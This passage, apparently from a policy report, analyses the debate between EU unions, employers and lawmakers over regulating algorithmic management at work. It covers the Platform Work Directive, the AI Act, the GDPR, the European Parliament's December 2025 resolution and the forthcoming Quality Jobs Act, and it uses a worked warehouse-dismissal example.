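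In an assessment discussed in June 2024, the ETUC (2024) wrote that the union movement had "left a strong imprint" on the chapter, and called it a baseline for a law on AI at work. This may overstate the unions' influence, because the Commission had already proposed better information and consultation before the ETUC agreed with those ideas in its resolution of September 2021. The ETUC did not get the ban on surveillance it wanted. Platforms may still monitor people if they disclose it and respect the limits of Article 7, and they must consult representatives but do not need their agreement.

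There is also hardly any experience with the rules. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write them into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, while others, such as Sweden and Bulgaria, have made partial progress (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Where national law is missing, they generally cannot rely on the directive against a private platform. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations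 to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*).

The ETUC has meanwhile tried to prepare unions to use the new rights. Eurofound's *European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes guide on algorithmic management* (2025) describes a manual that recommends collective bargaining and in-house data teams. The manual also suggests requesting workers' personal data and running controlled tests to show how an app treats different users.

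### A worked example: ten dismissals in a warehouse

Gerard Rinse Oosterwijk, an analyst at the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, wrote in Social Europe in 2023 that the platform law would set a precedent for other workplaces. In Social Europe's *Algorithmic management* (2024), he cited research by the Swedish union Handels on warehouse order pickers who follow automatic instructions through headsets and cannot overrule them even when a package is too heavy.

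In an invented example, a warehouse employs 200 people. A program counts the items each person picks per hour, ranks the workers and flags the lowest 5%, or ten people, for dismissal. A programmer wrote the rule, and the program learns nothing from data. It would still flag ten people if everyone became a fifth faster, and it makes no allowance for those who work in the aisle with the heaviest boxes.

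The AI Act would almost certainly not apply. It covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its Recital 12 excludes those that only execute rules defined by people. For the AI Act alone, the table therefore assumes that the employer uses a trained model and that the postponed high-risk rules already apply to it. For the Platform Work Directive, which applies with or without AI, the table assumes that the 200 are couriers employed by a delivery platform that ranks them by deliveries per hour. The GDPR and national dismissal law would apply in every case.

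| | AI Act (trained model) | Platform Work Directive (couriers) | ETUC proposal (original program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Before use | Before use, with main parameters and their importance | At the earliest possible stage, with a full overview |
| Role of representatives | Consultation only where other laws require it | Consultation | Agreement before any monitoring |
| Expert | No provision | Allowed, but the platform need not pay, as it has fewer than 250 workers | Employer pays |
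| Decision to dismiss | Human oversight, but no duty to have a human decide | A human decides | A human decides, on agreed criteria |
| Protection for overruling the software | None | For staff charged with oversight | For the person who decides |
| Rights of the ten | Explanation | Written reasons and review; correction or compensation if the decision infringed their rights | Revision, with no set deadline |

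The couriers would be much better informed than the warehouse workers are today, but they might still lose their jobs. A manager could read the ten files and confirm every dismissal, if national law allowed it. The couriers' best argument might be Article 12, because a rule under which the slowest always lose their jobs could put undue pressure on them and encourage them to ride dangerously. Article 11 also gives the platform two weeks from a request to answer it, but requires the platform to correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making that decision, so the deadline for the correction can pass before the deadline for the answer.

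Under the ETUC's proposal, the dispute would start earlier, because the employer would need an agreement before using the program to count each person's picks. The union might allow the count for planning shifts but not for dismissals. If it accepted the 5% rule in return for something else, however, the ten workers would find it harder to object, because their own union would have approved the criteria. How well collective control protected individual workers would therefore depend on how well their representatives bargained for them.

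### What the ETUC added in March 2025

The Executive Committee returned to the subject on 4 and 5 March 2025. The ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025) repeated the call for a directive and this time correctly named the platform law's chapter on algorithms as "a strong foundation". It called for workers and their representatives to be able to overturn AI decisions as well as challenge them. Its wording on monitoring is milder than in 2022. Monitoring must be "transparent and non-intrusive", and employers must ensure "the possibility for negotiated solutions". The ETUC did not withdraw its earlier demand for a veto, but a legislator could satisfy the new wording without granting one.

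The most important addition for workers concerns liability. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to obtain evidence and prove their claims. The ETUC condemned the withdrawal and warned that the blame could fall on workers who operate a system instead of the companies that chose it. It had already demanded in 2020 that employers carry the burden of proof.

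Other additions go well beyond workplaces that use AI. The ETUC asked the EU to hold companies responsible for the working conditions of people who label training data and moderate content, many of them in the Global South. It also called for consent from and payment to creators whose work trains AI models, mandatory reporting on AI's environmental footprint, stricter antitrust rules, and public investment in European infrastructure, possibly including a publicly funded social media platform. A directive under Article 153 could not deliver most of this, so the workplace directive is now only the first of seven points in a broader ETUC programme on AI.

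## Whether Europe needs a separate law: the employers' case, the evidence and the state of the dispute

Employers' organisations oppose a directive on algorithmic systems at work. They gave most of their reasons in early 2026, when the Commission consulted them on the Quality Jobs Act, a planned labour package that may contain such rules.

### The employers' case

In its reply to the first round, BusinessEurope (2026) argued that the EU already has a comprehensive set of rules. It listed ten laws that govern AI at work, including the GDPR, the AI Act, the framework directive on health and safety, and the directive on informing and consulting employees. It wrote that new requirements could "only delay" AI in Europe and might cancel what companies had gained from the Commission's simplification packages. BusinessEurope asked instead for a tool that gathers the existing requirements in one place,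 investment in skills, and lower compliance costs for small firms.

BusinessEurope objected more broadly to the Commission's description of good jobs as an "enabler" of competitiveness. It called this misleading, arguing that companies have to be competitive before they can pay for better conditions.

BusinessEurope also rejected the Platform Work Directive as a model, because lawmakers designed it for a very specific type of company. This objection has some merit, since a delivery platform usually has no supervisor on the spot to correct the software, whereas a factory that introduces a scheduling program usually does. But the difference is smaller where supervisors cannot overrule the program, as in some warehouses.

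The German employers' confederation (BDA) took a similar line. In a paper on AI at work, BDA (2026) asked legislators not to limit algorithmic management and warned that new rules would fragment the law further. It cited an estimate that generative AI could add up to €330 billion to GDP, and a survey in which 81% of respondents feared additional legal restrictions and 76% felt unsettled by unclear rules. These figures are weaker support than they look, because limits on monitoring or automated dismissal would not affect most uses of generative AI, which mostly means programs that produce text, images or code. Firms that find the rules unclear might also welcome a single clear law. In a later paper, BDA (2026) called for a "labour market omnibus" to simplify existing employment rules, including those on algorithmic management.

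SMEunited, which represents crafts and small firms, was less categorical. Its president, Petri Salminen, praised Europe's social model but said that good jobs required more competitive and productive small firms, EUbusiness reported.

The employers' best argument on costs is probably the burden on small firms. A company with 30 staff that buys a shift planner rarely has a lawyer or data specialist who could assess it. However, BusinessEurope did not estimate what new duties on algorithmic management would cost. Exempting small and medium-sized firms would leave out 99% of businesses, though a much smaller share of workers. Lawmakers could instead make the duties depend on what the software does, so that a program that prints a rota would need less scrutiny than one that selects people for dismissal.

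### Does existing law leave a gap?

The Commission's first consultation document described the AI Act and the GDPR as a comprehensive framework for digital technology at work. BusinessEurope agreed, but the ETUC (2026) disagreed, replying that the Commission itself had acknowledged that the two laws only partly cover algorithmic management.

The most obvious existing protection is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" also limits it, because an employer can argue that a manager made the decision after looking at the software's ranking. The EU's Court of Justice made this argument harder in December 2023, when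 it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A worker could try the same reasoning against a performance score, but would have to go to court to find out whether it works.

Article 88 of the GDPR, which the ETUC had cited in 2020, does not oblige member states to protect employees' data more strictly. The ETUC noted that several had done so and doubted that all would. It also feared that the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would let companies automate important decisions whenever they considered this necessary for a contract.

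In the resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), Members of the European Parliament shared the ETUC's doubts about consent and wrote that it should not make automated monitoring lawful. But consent is a smaller problem than it may seem, because employers can often rely on other grounds in the GDPR, such as a legitimate interest, and ruling out consent would leave those grounds in place.

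Data protection law has a more basic limit, which the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) identify in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. An employer can follow every data protection rule and still set unreasonable targets. A warehouse could collect only the number of items each person picks, tell everyone about it and delete the figures after a month, yet the pace could still be exhausting.

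Health and safety law covers part of this problem. The ETUC complained that the AI Act has no clear measures against constant physical and mental pressure, but the framework directive of 1989 already requires employers to assess risks to their workers' health and to consult workers or their representatives on how new technologies will affect safety and health. BusinessEurope even suggested clarifying that the duty to assess risks includes psychosocial and ergonomic ones. The employers' case is therefore stronger on health than on other subjects. But the directive gives workers no right to learn how a ranking works or to have a decision reviewed.

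The clearest gap concerns software that does not use AI, because the AI Act does not apply to it. BusinessEurope wrote that algorithmic management is firmly embedded in company workflows "extending beyond AI applications", and concluded that new rules would disrupt established processes. Its remark about use beyond AI supports the ETUC's point. BusinessEurope's list of ten laws also includes the Platform Work Directive, which does not cover ordinary employers. As the ETUC observed, a courier who works through an app may now have better protection than an employee whose employer uses similar software.

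Employers want the EU to enforce existing law before it adds more. With the AI Act, this would mean a long wait, because its high-risk rules for employment software start only in December 2027. Once they apply, the EU could learn whether notice and human oversight are enough for the systems the Act covers, but not how to protect workers from other software. Schömann saw the weakening of the Act as a reason to legislate now.

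Neither side applies the argument for waiting consistently. BusinessEurope supported changes to the AI Act before its main rules applied, while the ETUC said that the EU should not change the Act or the GDPR until it had properly implemented and evaluated them. The ETUC can answer that it wants to regulate matters these laws leave out, which does not require judging how well they work.

The ETUC was less convincing when it turned to examples. It cited four case studies from its research institute:

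- In the United Kingdom, an algorithm lowered many pupils' exam grades in 2020.
- In the Netherlands, tax authorities wrongly accused around 26,000 parents of benefit fraud, partly on the basis of automated risk profiles.
- In France, the tax authorities introduced software that finds undeclared swimming pools, and largely excluded land surveyors from its design.
- In Serbia, social workers could not correct an automated system that decided on welfare benefits.

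The ETUC called the parallels with work "structurally similar". The cases show what can happen when officials cannot or do not correct a system. But none involves an employer who used software to monitor or dismiss staff, so they provide little evidence about gaps in labour law.

### How common algorithmic management is and how it affects workers

The European Parliament cites estimates ranging from a quarter to 80% of companies. The difference probably depends on whether a survey counts ordinary scheduling and time-recording software. Some surveys also report the share of firms and others the share of workers, so their percentages are not comparable.

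| What the survey counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| EU firms with at least 10 employees that use AI | About 20%, up from 13.5% in 2024 | ETUC, from Eurostat |
| Small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU firms that use AI or algorithmic management | 42% | Aloisi and De Stefano, from a Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026 |
| European firms that use algorithmic management for evaluation | 35% | European Parliament, from the OECD |
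| EU workers whose performance a computer program monitors | 26.5% | European Parliament, from the European Working Conditions Survey 2024 |
| EU workers who receive tasks through a computer system | 27.4% | European Parliament, from the same survey |

The Flash Eurobarometer is the most recent of these surveys, but its 42% figure covers firms that use either AI or algorithmic management, so a firm that only uses a chatbot to draft letters could count. Aloisi and De Stefano add that 36% said they currently use such systems to monitor performance. If that means 36% of the firms that use such systems, it is about 15% of all the firms surveyed. The survey also leaves out the largest companies, where computer monitoring is more common. Nearly half of the employers surveyed distrusted AI for decisions about staff.

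The figures for workers give a better idea of how many people a directive might help. Software monitors the performance of more than a quarter of EU workers, so the practice has spread well beyond delivery apps. The survey does not show how many of these workers face serious consequences.

Unions do not seem to be alone in seeing a problem. The OECD surveyed managers at over 6,000 firms in six countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. According to the European Parliament, 60% of managers believed that algorithmic management improved their own decisions, but nearly two-thirds had some concern about the tools they used. Some 28% worried that responsibility for wrong decisions was unclear, 27% could not follow the software's logic, and 27% thought the software did not adequately protect workers' health. These figures reflect managers' opinions and do not measure the quality of decisions.

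The main evidence on effects on workers is a Eurofound study, cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, that associated algorithmic performance monitoring with greater job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The ETUC reported similar results from its own institute, including more hectic work and lower job security. An association does not prove that the software caused the strain, since employers may be more likely to monitor jobs that were already stressful, such as call-centre work. Even so, employers cannot assume that the health risks are small.

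Both sides also quote the Commission's public opinion survey on AI at work. BusinessEurope cited the 62% of Europeans who view robots and AI at work positively, while the ETUC cited the 84% who want more protection of workers' privacy and the 77% who want workers' representatives involved in the design and use of the technology. These results are compatible, because respondents can view the technology positively and still want rules for it.

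Only 18% of people in work had received a detailed explanation of the digital technologies their employer used, which is a more telling result. Employers could blame poor enforcement of the GDPR, which already requires them to tell people how their data is used. If poor enforcement is the cause, a new right to information would also do little without inspectors to enforce it. The ETUC accordingly criticised the AI Act for giving labour inspectorates no role in oversight.

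### Consultation, agreement and the speed of adoption

BusinessEurope warned that obstacles to introducing AI would harm Europe's productivity, but cited no study in which consulting workers had caused a delay. The available experiment, an OECD study of three German firms, suggests otherwise. Aloisi and De Stefano report that it found consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality.

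Three firms are too few to settle the matter, and companies that agree to such an experiment may already be unusually willing to listen to their staff. German managers also have long experience with works councils, which many employers elsewhere lack. The experiment concerned consultation, so it does not show what would happen if unions could block a system.

Even if consultation is worthwhile, employers may do less of it without a law than would be best for everyone, because management bears the delay and the cost of meetings while some of the benefits go to workers. The disappointing results of the 2020 framework agreement fit this explanation but do not prove it.

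BusinessEurope nevertheless wants the EU to trust employers and unions to find solutions for their own company or sector. The ETUC answered that bargaining on AI remains insufficient. It noted that employers had quit European talks on telework in their final stage, after 13 months. It also cited a digitalisation agreement between unions and central government employers, who had jointly asked the EU to make it binding. At least some public employers therefore accept the need for a law.

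There is a separate dispute over how much power workers' representatives should have. Parliament wants employers to consult them under the EU's 2002 directive on information and consultation. Each country chooses whether the directive covers companies with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20. Employers must consult on major changes "with a view to reaching an agreement" but can go ahead without one. Aloisi and De Stefano consider this too weak, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence. They want collective bargaining to cover both the introduction and design of such systems.

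In 2022 the ETUC demanded that employers reach an agreement before they monitor staff, but it left open what happens if the two sides cannot agree. Germany already has a similar rule. Its Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if there is no agreement. However, this right exists only where employees have elected a works council. At EU level, consultation is more likely than co-determination, because co-determination requires a unanimous vote.

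In its January 2026 reply, the ETUC went beyond control of the software and demanded that the Quality Jobs Act also require mechanisms for sharing the profits from AI, such as wage increases or shorter working hours without loss of pay. The EU could hardly prescribe wage increases, because Article 153 excludes pay.

### What Parliament asked for in December 2025

Parliament adopted its resolution on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. It used Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it ask the Commission for a legislative proposal but not compel one. In a statement republished by industriAll Europe, the ETUC called the vote "a clear and urgent signal" and asked for binding legislation in the Quality Jobs Act.

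In paragraph 27 of its text, the European Parliament asks the Commission to carry out an impact assessment, including tests of the effects on competitiveness and small firms, and then to submit a proposal based on the result and the treaty articles it names. The annex sets out what the law should contain "if" the Commission submits a proposal after these steps. Parliament therefore asked for legislation, but gave the Commission a reason to decline if the assessment was unfavourable.

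Other parts of the resolution could support the employers' case. Parliament wants to avoid overlapping laws and unnecessary burdens, especially for small firms, and says companies' use of the technology should be "meticulously overseen rather than restrained". But it accepts the unions' central claim that existing law leaves gaps, and it calls for equal treatment of platform workers and other workers.

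The recommendations in the annex would extend much of the Platform Work Directive to all workers and employers:

- Employers would have to tell workers in writing what the systems do, what data they use and how they affect working conditions.
- They would have to consult on new systems, and on updates, that directly affect pay, evaluation, task allocation or working time.
- A human would have to decide on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, changes in pay and disciplinary measures.
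- Workers could ask for an explanation and a review, and could request a check of the whole system if they had good reason to suspect bias or a danger to health.
- Labour inspectorates would monitor the systems and have access to information about them.

Parliament would also ban the processing of workers' biometric data. Read literally, the ban would cover fingerprint door locks, so a legislator would have to narrow it. In the hypothetical warehouse with 200 workers, the employer would have to consult before introducing the ranking, but could still use it if the workers' representatives objected. A manager would have to decide on the ten dismissals.

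The ETUC welcomed the resolution but wanted a more explicit duty for companies to set up a body in which management and workers discuss the introduction of AI.

In its reply to Parliament, the Commission repeated its "commitment to respond with a legislative act" to requests of this type, according to Agence Europe, which considered the Commission's intentions vague. The commitment was subject to proportionality, subsidiarity and the outcome of the consultation with unions and employers. The Commission did not promise the content that Parliament had recommended, so a short law on transparency could fulfil the commitment.

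### The Quality Jobs Act on the eve of publication

The ETUC traces the planned law to a promise that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made at its Berlin congress in 2023. Her later instructions to Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for social policy, were more guarded. According to the ETUC, they mention "an initiative on algorithmic management" and "possible legislation on AI in the workplace".

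According to Agence Europe, when the European Commission opened the first consultation on 4 December 2025, it described the Quality Jobs Act as either a law or a package of initiatives, "not all of them legislative". Twelve trade union organisations and 22 employers' organisations took part. In the second round, which ran until 28 September 2026, the Commission proposed to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. It still had not said whether it would propose one directive or several instruments, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*.

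Mînzatu hoped the quality jobs law, with a chapter on algorithmic management, would be adopted in early December. The Commission has since planned to publish it on 15 December. On 7 December, unions were already asking the Commission to rework it, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026).

Susanna Salovaara, head of the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, had warned in November, in Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), that the political climate could weaken the rules on AI at work. The unions also have other priorities for the package. On 1 December, 800 workers from construction, transport, agriculture and food, and hospitality rallied outside the Commission's headquarters for limits on subcontracting. Their federations will judge the Act by whether it contains binding rules on subcontracting and labour intermediaries,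 according to EFBWW, the European federation of building and woodworkers. The Commission could therefore satisfy some unions while offering little on algorithms.

Even a strong proposal would not apply in workplaces for years, because Parliament and the governments would have to agree on it and member states would then have to write it into national law. Almost five years passed between the Commission's proposal for the Platform Work Directive and the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, employers would have to comply with rules on algorithmic management from late 2031.
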